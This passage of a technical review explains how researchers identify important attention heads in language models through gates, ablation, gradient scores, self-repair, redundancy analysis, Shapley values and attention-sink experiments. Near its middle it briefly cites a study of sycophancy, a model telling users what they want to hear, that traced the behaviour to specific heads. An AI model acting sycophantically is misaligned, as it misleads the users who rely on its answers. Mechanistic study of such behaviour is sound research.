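| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 22.0 |
| DuoAttention, natural text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 77.4 | 43.0 |
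| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, natural text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 81.6 | 38.0 |

On recall, PruLong beat DuoAttention by 16 points when both trained on passkeys, and training on natural text added another 26. Natural text made DuoAttention worse at recall, which agrees with the earlier finding that its gates learn poorly from such text. The comparison somewhat disadvantages DuoAttention, whose designers gave a full cache to half of the heads in a similar model. But both methods had to pick the same number of heads from the same model, so the large gap in recall means that some heads count as retrieval heads under one method and streaming heads under the other.

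Masks that Bhaskar and colleagues trained with a target of 70% did best with 70% of heads restricted, so one ranking of the heads doesn't work equally well for every proportion of restricted heads. The labels also depend on how the software feeds in the prompt. When it processed the prompt in pieces of 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000, scores for both methods dropped by up to 20%. The size of the pieces affects how much text a restricted head can attend to, and a head that works well with more text may fail with less.

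Tan and colleagues note that DuoAttention's assignment stays fixed once the identification stage ends. PruLong's final masks are also fixed. A head that needs distant text only in legal documents therefore gets one label for all texts, and whether that label is "retrieval" depends on whether the training text included enough of them.

### One retrieval head or three

Gates are easiest to check in a model with very few of them. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models in which three of every four layers compress the past into a state of fixed size and the fourth uses ordinary attention. They found that the compressing layers tend to learn retrieval first. This leaves the attention layers little error to learn from, so they don't take over the long-distance work that designers include them to do.

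To change this, Shen and colleagues froze the compressing layers for about the first eleventh of training. They then used DuoAttention's method to compare a 510-million-parameter model trained this way with a standard one. Each model had six attention layers with two KV heads per layer, so 12 gates covered all its attention heads.

Shen and colleagues ranked the heads by gate value and cumulatively blocked them from attending to distant text, starting with the lowest-ranked. After each step, they tested the model on 640 questions about passkeys, counting an answer as correct if its first token was right. In the standard model, accuracy dropped substantially only when they restricted the highest-ranked head. In the other model, it dropped sharply when they restricted the last three heads. The researchers conclude that the standard model has one retrieval head and the other has three.

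The count of three is approximate, because the test restricted eight heads and then ten, but never nine. Restricting heads cumulatively also can't show what each of the last three does alone, and the comparison uses only one training run of each kind. Still, the gates correctly ranked the heads that mattered at the top. The model with more retrieval heads also scored higher on a set of recall tests, at 34.7% against 30.5%. Two models with the same design and training text can evidently divide retrieval differently among their heads, so a head at a given layer and number may not have the same role in another training run.

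### Heads that a task needs

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) returned to gates that scale a head's output, with the model's weights frozen. Each query head has its own gate, so heads that share keys and values can get different scores. The researchers fit the gates on a dataset that represents a task to make the correct answers as likely as possible, without needing a hypothesis about what any head does.

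A single fit would leave an ambiguity. If a gate ends near 1, the task may need the head, or the head may have no effect and training had no reason to move the gate. Nam and colleagues resolve this by adding a small pressure and fitting the gates twice, once with the pressure toward open gates and once with it toward closed ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

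They clip the function $\sigma^{-1}$ to keep the pressure small. It rises as a gate opens, so a positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates and gives the fit $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards closed gates and gives $G^-$. Both fits start from the same gates, trained beforehand with $\lambda = 0$, so that differences between them come from the pressure.

A head that the task depends on stays open even under pressure to close, because the wrong answers caused by closing it would outweigh that pressure. A harmful head stays closed even under pressure to open, and a head that makes no difference opens or closes according to the pressure. The table shows three heads with invented gate values and the scores that Nam and colleagues' formulas give them.

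| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Heads A and C would look the same with $G^+$ alone, and heads B and C would look the same with $G^-$ alone, so telling all three roles apart requires both fits.

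Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using math, syntax and common-sense tasks. In the syntax tasks, 63.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and 25.6% did for facilitation. About twice as many heads (52.6%) were facilitating in the math tasks.

They checked the scores by switching heads fully on or off in order of score, while keeping the other gates at their $G^+$ values. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct answer less likely, switching off irrelevant heads changed almost nothing, and switching off interfering heads made the correct answer more likely until no such heads were left. The labels therefore predict the effect of removing a head, which an attention map can't do. But the check used the same gate settings that had produced the scores, so it confirms that the fitting worked without showing whether removing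 the same head from the intact model would have the same effect.

Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with causal mediation analysis, which copies a head's output from an intact prompt into a corrupted one to test whether this restores the right answer. They repeated two earlier mediation studies on a 3-billion-parameter model. One looked for heads that encode the task in word-pair exercises such as antonyms, and the other looked for heads that apply abstract patterns such as ABA. In both domains, the heads identified by mediation analysis scored much higher for facilitation than the other heads.

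The agreement holds in only one direction, since many heads with high facilitation scores did not stand out in the mediation analysis. Nam and colleagues describe gating as more sensitive and mediation as more precise. That would explain the extra heads, but some could also be false positives. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, which makes high scores more likely.

### Different heads in different runs

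The researchers fitted the gates with ten random seeds for every model and task because the labels change from one fit to the next. The table shows the share of heads that scored at least 0.5, as a range over the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
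| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Math | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

In the syntax tasks, only about 1% of heads facilitated in all ten runs, while about 70% did so at least once. The share of heads that facilitated at least once and the share that interfered at least once add up to between 119% and 129%, depending on the model, so at least 19% to 29% of heads must have received both labels over the ten runs.

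If each head had an independent 25.6% chance of facilitating in each of the ten runs, about 95% would facilitate at least once and almost none would do so every time. If roles were completely fixed, 25.6% of heads would facilitate in every run and the rest never would. The observed figures lie between these two cases. About 30% of heads never facilitated, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so some heads are much more likely than others to facilitate. Roles were more stable on math, where 18% to 38% of heads facilitated in all ten runs, compared with about 0.2% if each head had an independent 52.6% chance in each run.

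Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. If four heads can do the same job and the task needs only one, pressure to close gates would close three of their gates and leave one open, and which one stays open would depend on small random differences. Each head would then facilitate in about a quarter of runs, although all four do the same thing in the intact model.

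Some of the variation may instead be noise in the fitting, particularly for heads whose effects are so weak that their gates can end up on either side of 0.5. In either case, a label from one run is unreliable. This matters for the number head and the full-stop head of Qwen3-4B, whose roles come from a single set of jointly trained TRIM-KV gates.

The overall proportions varied much less than the individual labels. Nam and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of scores in all four models. It is therefore safer to say, for example, that about a quarter of the heads are enough for these syntax tasks than to list the heads in that quarter.

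### Splitting a task in two

A facilitating head may contribute to any part of a task. For example, a prompt might give ten pairs of opposites and then a new word. The model has to infer from the examples that it should give opposites, and retrieve the opposite of the new word. Ordinary head gating marks heads that contribute to either step as facilitating.

Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version that uses two forms of the same task. One form gives the ten examples. The other states the instruction in words and gives a single example. One set of gates then trains to preserve performance on one form while destroying it on the other:

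$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(G;\, D_{\text{retain}}) - \mathcal{L}(G;\, D_{\text{forget}})$$

A head that produces antonyms should stay open, because both forms of the task need it. A head that infers the task from examples should close when the gates are trained to make the model forget the ten-example form. The researchers trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. The model lost the sixth task too, which would not have happened if the closed heads had only handled particular words.

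Gates trained to forget the ten-example form lowered accuracy on that form of the new task to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. Gates trained to forget the instruction form showed a similar pattern in reverse. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates that preserved the use of examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%. Gates that preserved the use of instructions were less selective, lowering accuracy with examples from 98% to 0% but also accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

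Nam and colleagues count three of the six tasks as robust when the gates preserved instructions and four when they preserved examples. The antonym task best illustrates the idea, but it is in neither group, so the separation did not work well there. The two prompt forms also differ in length and in the number of examples, so the closed heads may handle long lists of pairs in general. The experiment does show that the model can lose the ability to do a task presented in one form while keeping much of that ability in the other, and that some of the heads involved are the same across tasks.

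### What one number per head can identify

Different kinds of gate can give opposite results for the same head without contradiction. A previous-token head that supports induction needs only nearby tokens, so DuoAttention should give it a gate near 0, which marks it as "streaming" but does not mean it is unimportant. The same head may be essential for continuing a repeated sequence, and on that task causal head gating should score it near 1 for facilitation.

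A method's labels can change meaning when other researchers borrow it. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used causal head gating to look for heads behind confident mistakes. They call a head interfering if its gate stays open when training favors open gates and closes when training favors closed ones, which is how Nam and colleagues define an irrelevant head. Switching off the heads that Ren and colleagues labelled interfering for confident correct answers cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from about 60% to 43%. Switching off irrelevant or harmful heads should not lower accuracy. They typically trained the gates on fewer than 50 questions, so the labels may not have held for the rest of the test.

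A more careful design compares the chosen heads with random ones from the same layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) made this comparison in its search for heads that affect whether a model reports the position of a signal injected into its activations. A jointly trained binary mask selected about 3% to 4% of the heads in three models. Swapping these heads' outputs between runs with and without the signal changed the reports more than swapping the outputs of the same number of random heads from the same layers. The study calls them gate heads based only on this effect and does not use the mask to claim what each one computes.

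Nam and colleagues state the same limit for their own method. It identifies which heads matter but not why. A facilitating head might copy a name, suppress a wrong answer or supply a signal that a later head needs, and its gate would be near 1 in each case. *HydraHead* (2026) chooses which heads should keep full attention by replacing head outputs one at a time instead of using gates. It then traces which earlier heads feed the important ones, so it recovers some of the connections between heads.

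A reading gate such as DuoAttention's could still help show what the Qwen3-4B head that keeps full stops uses them for. If the head uses them only as sinks, the first tokens should serve equally well, and the gate could close without much change in the output. If the full stops hold summaries that the model uses, the gate should stay open, as long as the training text requires those summaries. Passkeys made of random words would not require them, so the gate would have to be trained on natural text. Even an open gate would show only that the head must read something from the middle of the text, so deleting the full stops would be a more direct test.

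## Removing heads to measure their importance

A researcher can also estimate a head's importance by ablation, which means removing the head, running the model again and seeing what changes. Unlike gates, ablation needs no training. Its results depend on what replaces the head's output, which behavior the researcher measures, and whether other components can make up for the loss.

### What replaces a removed head

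Later layers were trained with the head's output in the residual stream, so removing the head requires a replacement for that output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resampling ablation uses the head's output on another text.

Suppose a head's output along one direction is always 9, 10 or 11, depending on the text. Zero ablation changes it to 0, a value that later layers never normally receive. They may malfunction as a result, even if they never used the difference between 9 and 11. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes only the information about the text. But if a head's output is always −10 or 10, the mean is 0, which later layers also never normally receive. Resampling replaces the output with the head's output on another text, so the value is always one the head produces, but it may carry misleading information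 from that text.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried zero and mean ablation to cut models down to the parts that one task needs. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output, and proves that zero, mean and resampling ablation do at least as much damage. Zero ablation is the right test for an engineer who wants to delete a head, but the other methods come closer to testing whether the model uses the head's information about the current text.

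### Estimating importance from gradients

Testing a thousand heads one at a time is slow. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found a way to estimate all the effects together. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and calculated how steeply the loss $L$ changes as the mask moves away from 1:

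$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass per text $x$ give an estimate for every head. The absolute value prevents a head's benefit on one text from cancelling its harm on another.

Michel and colleagues studied BERT and an English-to-French translation model, both small by current standards. They first zeroed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest $I_h$. Although most heads were dispensable individually, the translation model could lose only about 20% of its heads together without noticeable harm, and BERT about 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

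The result also depends on whether the remaining heads can adapt. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that studies that hold the other heads fixed, as Michel and colleagues did, mostly find little connection between a head's importance and how interpretable its attention pattern is. Voita and colleagues let the other heads adapt while closing gates, and the surviving heads tended to have recognizable roles.

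### Heads that attend to the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can do without the heads that mostly attend to the first token, the usual attention sink. A head's sink score is its average attention to that token over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,1}$$

Researchers zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly changed accuracy in any of the three models. Removing a head with a low score had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy. A high score therefore suggests that a head is dispensable on this test, but a low score doesn't show that the head matters.

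High-scoring heads were most common in deeper layers. In Qwen3-4B, TRIM-KV's retention scores also showed attention sinks mainly in later layers. Llama-3.1-8B was a partial exception because its sink scores were also raised in early layers, where removing a head sometimes lowered accuracy.

These results are consistent with the finding by Xiao and colleagues that evicting the first tokens ruins a model's predictions. Eviction makes a sink head add irrelevant content, while zeroing the head's output changes little if the head was adding almost nothing. A token can therefore be essential to a head's cache even when the model doesn't need the head, so a high retention score for the first token is little evidence that the head is important.

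Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads together, but none from the first or last layer. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 10.21 | 11.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 0.648 | 0.624 | 10.21 | 16.03 |
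| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 0.673 | 0.669 | 7.71 | 11.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 7.71 | 20.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 17.31 | 19.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 0.649 | 0.602 | 17.31 | 34.87 |

Choosing which heads to remove by their sink score preserved accuracy better than choosing them by the size of their weights or by Wanda-SP, which combines weights and activations. There was no comparison with removing heads at random, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the score and how much to the models' general tolerance for losing heads.

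### Why accuracy and perplexity disagree

Llama-3.1-8B kept 94% of its average accuracy after a quarter of its heads were removed, but its perplexity nearly tripled. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model ranks first. If removing heads lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.40 and raises that of the runner-up from 0.15 to 0.30, the model still answers correctly, so accuracy doesn't change. Perplexity depends on the probability itself, so the same drop multiplies that item's contribution by 1.75.

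Perplexity also covers every part of a text, including names, dates and rare words that have little to do with a multiple-choice question. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual text. A rise from 7.71 to 20.55 means that this mean fell from about 13% to about 5%.

Perplexity and accuracy can favor different methods of choosing which heads to remove. On Llama-3.1-8B at 25%, Wanda-SP gave a much better perplexity than the sink score (10.75 against 20.55) but a worse average accuracy (0.572 against 0.631). The choice of text may contribute, because Sok and colleagues computed the sink scores on MMLU questions, and a head that is idle on those questions could be active on an encyclopedia article.

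Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide serious damage, so heads that seem nearly redundant on those tests can be important on others. Removing 12.5% of Qwen3-4B's heads lowered its multiple-choice average by only 0.006, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require written solutions, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Small changes in probability matter more in a long solution because one wrong step can spoil it.

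### Inactive heads

A head can contribute little without attending to the first token. It might divide its attention among several tokens with short value vectors, or among values that cancel out. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve scores for finding such heads. Some used only attention weights, while others used the value vectors or the head's output. The most reliable was the average length of the output, divided by the average for all heads in the same layer:

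$$\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert o_{t,h}\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert o_{t,j}\rVert}$$

Here $o_{t,h}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $t$, before the output matrix is applied, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. A score of 0.1 means the head's outputs are a tenth as long as the layer's average.

They zeroed the heads that each score flagged and measured how many they could remove before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. Unlike Sok and colleagues, they chose the heads separately for each input, so a head could be off for one question and on for the next. The table gives the largest share of heads they could remove using each kind of score.

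| Model | Attention to the first token | Best of the other eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The comparison favors the last column because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model. Even so, relative output length alone was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and attention to the first token was best for 3.

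The OLMo-2 models help explain the difference. To flag 15% of the heads in one of them on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the cut-off for attention to the first token to 0.077. Many of the flagged heads may therefore have given over 90% of their attention to other tokens, and so hardly have been sinks. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU but often in early layers on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. When they flagged heads by output length instead, the cut-off and the layers stayed much the same across three tests.

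This supports the argument by Kobayashi and colleagues that attention weights need correcting for the length of the vectors they multiply. However, a short output can still matter, and a long output can be the same for every text. If a head's output is long but constant, zero ablation would make the head look necessary, while mean ablation would show that it carries no information about the text.

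### Important heads are scattered through the layers

Averaging importance over a layer can hide the heads that matter. If one head in a layer of 16 has an importance of 0.16 and the others have none, the layer averages 0.01, the same as a layer in which every head scores 0.01.

*HydraHead* measured how much importance varies among heads in the same layer of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 query heads each. For each retrieval prompt, the researchers made a second version with a different answer, such as another number of the same length. They replaced one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the second answer. A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it shifted the preference completely. The researchers held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so later heads couldn't compensate.

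Only 29 of the 448 heads, or 6.5%, scored at least 0.01, while 407 scored below 0.005. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all heads in a layer matter equally and close to 1 when one head has all the importance, averaged 0.622 within layers and ranged from 0.399 to 0.915. In a layer of 16 heads, the coefficient would be about 0.622 if six heads shared all the importance equally. Ten layers contained both a critical head and several that the model could do without.

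The researchers confirmed the ranking by replacing the outputs of several heads at once while the model processed the prompt, before it generated its answer. Replacing the top-ranked heads, about 1% of the total, reduced retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while replacing the same number of random heads left it nearly perfect.

They also built models in which a quarter of the heads kept full attention and the rest used a more efficient form that compresses earlier tokens. The table gives accuracy at retrieving one item from texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens.

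| How the heads with full attention were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most important heads in the whole model | 81.7% |
| Most important heads in each layer | 65.2% |
| The same positions in every layer | 62.6% |
| Random heads from the whole model | 33.0% |

Giving each layer an equal share lowered performance by 16.5 percentage points, even with the best heads in each layer. This also limits what we can conclude from layer averages of retention scores, because a layer that looks sparse on average may still contain a head that retrieval depends on.

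### Attention without effect

A head can attend strongly to a relevant word without affecting the answer. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose between translations that differed in one word, such as a German pronoun whose gender depends on an earlier sentence.

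Maka and colleagues changed how much attention a head gave to a chosen word instead of removing the head. This let them separate three properties. The average weight shows whether the head attends to the word. Forcing the weight down to 0.01 shows whether the model relies on that attention, and forcing it up to 0.99 shows whether more attention would help.

In EuroLLM 1.7B, several heads had high average attention to a relevant word, but forcing it higher didn't improve accuracy. The researchers also tried weights from 0.01 to 0.99 on two of these heads and found no significant drop. If the heads had already been attending as much as was useful, the lower weights should have reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that other heads do the same work, and point to one in the next layer that attends to nearly the same place. By contrast, forcing a different head to attend to the English pronoun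 raised accuracy on the German pronoun test by 3.6 percentage points, from 83.1%.

Testing every combination of head and word would have been too slow, so they used gradients to shortlist about 3% of the combinations for most of the tests. They calculated the gradient with respect to the attention weights, whereas Michel and colleagues calculated it with respect to a mask on the whole head. For single examples, this gradient could change sign as the weight moved from 0.01 to 0.99. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it can mispredict the effect of a large one. Averaging the gradient over many examples was more reliable.

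### Self-repair

Removing a head can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced a case of repair in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the house. Ben gave a drink to", three heads copy the name "Anna" into the prediction. Two later heads normally suppress a name the model is already predicting. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, the later heads had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the repair.

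Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured repair for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect, $DE$, is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount, so they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

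If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation study would measure the head's importance as 0.2, even though it normally contributes 0.5.

Some of this repair needs no backup head at all. Before making its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, with nothing else left to react, the change is

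$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from sparse sets of neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons, which normally erase part of a head's output.

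Self-repair also varies too much to be corrected for simply. In Pythia models, the amount of self-repair for the same head differed widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers partly reverse the previous layer's output even in intact models. This happened in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, and each layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. This could produce some self-repair. If the next layer normally cancels 30% of a head's output, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the net loss is only 70% of that output. Such correction can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without it.

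### When either of two heads is enough

Redundancy can hide a head's importance even if no later component changes its behavior. Suppose heads A and B both copy the same name, and either copy is enough for the right answer. The table uses invented accuracies to compare this backup pair with a chain in which B depends on information from A, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head.

| | Backup pair | Chain |
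|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both heads | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with A only | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with B only | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from removing one head | 0 points | 40 points |
| Loss from removing both | 40 points | 40 points |
| Shapley value of each head | 20 points | 20 points |

In the backup pair, each head has zero importance alone, but the pair is worth 40 points. Gradients don't solve the problem. If masks $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ scale the two heads, a smooth version of the backup pair's accuracy is

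$$V = 50 + 40\,[1-(1-\xi_A)(1-\xi_B)]$$

The slope with respect to $\xi_A$ is $40(1-\xi_B)$, which is zero when B is fully on. By symmetry, the slope with respect to $\xi_B$ is zero when A is fully on.

Removing heads in groups reveals interactions that single removals miss. If removing a group does more damage than the sum of its heads' individual effects, the heads probably back each other up. If it does less, they probably depend on each other. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removed heads singly, in pairs and in larger groups. It identified three heads in layers 18 and 22 as backups for one another. It also found a head in layer 30 whose removal mattered, though the study's attention measures had missed it.

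*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found the opposite pattern for induction. It separately mean-ablated five induction heads, the rest of the larger group that contains them, and the whole group. In four models, the effects of ablating the two parts added up to much more than the effect of ablating the whole group, as in the chain. Large groups also need careful controls. In Pythia-2.8B, the group had 443 of the 1,024 heads, so any comparison group with the same number of heads per layer had to share some of them. The study's control group shared 222, and removing this control group destroyed 90.5% of the measured ability.

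Sometimes a head appears to have no effect only because the measure is too coarse. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* studied images whose colors contradict common knowledge, and removed 21 Qwen-VL 7B heads that promote the common-knowledge answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the model's answer, removing just one head never changed it. Yet removing single heads shifted the logits by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads contributed small amounts that added up. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

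Redundancy may also increase with scale. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a head and rescaled another in the same layer to measure how much of the damage this could undo. On average, the best substitute undid 27% of the damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 44% in the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers did the rescaling, so the model may compensate less on its own. Still, removing one head at a time may underestimate importance more in larger models.

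### Sharing credit among heads

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a group's total effect among its members. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies them to heads by switching heads on in every possible order and averaging the improvement that each head brings:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{A \in P}\big[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of orders, $A$ contains the heads that are already on when $h$ joins, and $V$ is the gain in performance over the model with all heads off. In the backup pair, the first head to join adds 40 points and the second adds nothing, so each head averages 20 over the two orders. In the chain, the first adds nothing and the second adds 40, so each again averages 20. Shapley values are thus positive for backup heads that single removal misses, but distinguishing a backup from a necessary partner requires the results for the separate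 combinations.

The number of combinations of heads to remove doubles with each additional head. A layer of 12 heads has 4,096, and no computer could test every combination of a thousand heads. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) shortens the calculation by considering only single heads and pairs. The method scores heads by how varied their most-attended tokens are and how much the heads share them, so it doesn't measure the heads' effect on a task. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0.

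The method also has a sign error. Information that two heads share should lower their scores under the paper's general formula, but the formula for pairs adds it. Two identical heads therefore each score 1.5 times their individual information, instead of the 0.5 times that a Shapley calculation would give. The pruning result may still be useful, but we can't use the scores to identify redundant heads.

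Researchers can test every combination of heads when the group is small. Chen and colleagues did this for the 12 heads in the last layer of an image classifier, where there are 924 ways to keep six. The best choices changed the classifier's output probabilities about a quarter as much as keeping the six heads with the highest gradient scores did. Accuracy barely differed (82.4% against 81.5%), which is another case of a coarse measure hiding a difference.

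Backups also complicate the proposed test of the head in Qwen3-4B that keeps full stops. If deleting the full stops from that head's cache changed nothing, another head might still hold the same information, or a later layer might repair the loss. A researcher would also need to delete the full stops from the caches of other heads that keep many of them, first separately and then together with the original head. If the joint deletion had a much larger effect than the separate ones, that would suggest that these heads back each other up.

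## Experiments that tell attention sinks from summary tokens

A gate that keeps full stops for thousands of tokens may be keeping them as attention sinks or as summary tokens. Heavy attention, a high retention score and damage from deleting the full stops would fit either explanation. Researchers have to change what a token stores without changing the head's attention to tell the two apart.

The first token of a text is easier to classify than a full stop. Language models that generate text read from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself and can't store anything about the words after it. If every text opens with the same start marker, that marker's key and value are the same in every text. A sink on the start marker can therefore do nothing or add a fixed signal, but it can't summarize the text. A full stop could do any of the three because it comes after its sentence.

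### How researchers found sinks

According to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the discovery of attention sinks began in the summer of 2023 with an attempt to let chatbots hold endless conversations. Predictions collapsed whenever the first few tokens dropped out of the cache. In attention maps of Llama-2, most layers gave large amounts of attention to those tokens whatever the model was predicting, which suggested a reason for the collapse. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens sinks, after graph-theory nodes with incoming connections but no outgoing ones.

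StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. This held perplexity stable over 4 million tokens, although the model can no longer attend to tokens that have left the window.

They also trained two models with 160 million parameters, identical except that one had a special sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only its sink token to stay stable, while the ordinary one needed several initial tokens. A third model added a fixed 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head could give the text less than its full attention. It still needed several initial tokens, so allowing heads to do this is not enough by itself, perhaps because they must also be able to learn how strongly the alternative competes with the text for attention.

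### Why sinks form

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues traced sinks to the rule that softmax weights must sum to one. They trained models with about 60 million parameters and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the standard softmax model, 18.2% of heads did. With sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately, the share fell to 0.4% and the model predicted text slightly better. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to one, the share rose to 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and made predictions slightly worse.

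In their most informative experiment, they gave each head an extra learned key with a fixed value vector. The table shows the results for value vectors of increasing norm.

| Length of the fixed value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

When the extra key had a value of zero, it couldn't add anything to the output, yet it completely replaced the first token as the sink. When its value was long, it would have added a large unwanted vector every time a head attended to it, and the models went back to using the first token, whose value they could adjust. The quality of prediction barely changed. This is good evidence that these models tend to form sinks that contribute little to the output, though the models were tiny. The same pattern appears in the much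 larger LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vectors are far shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

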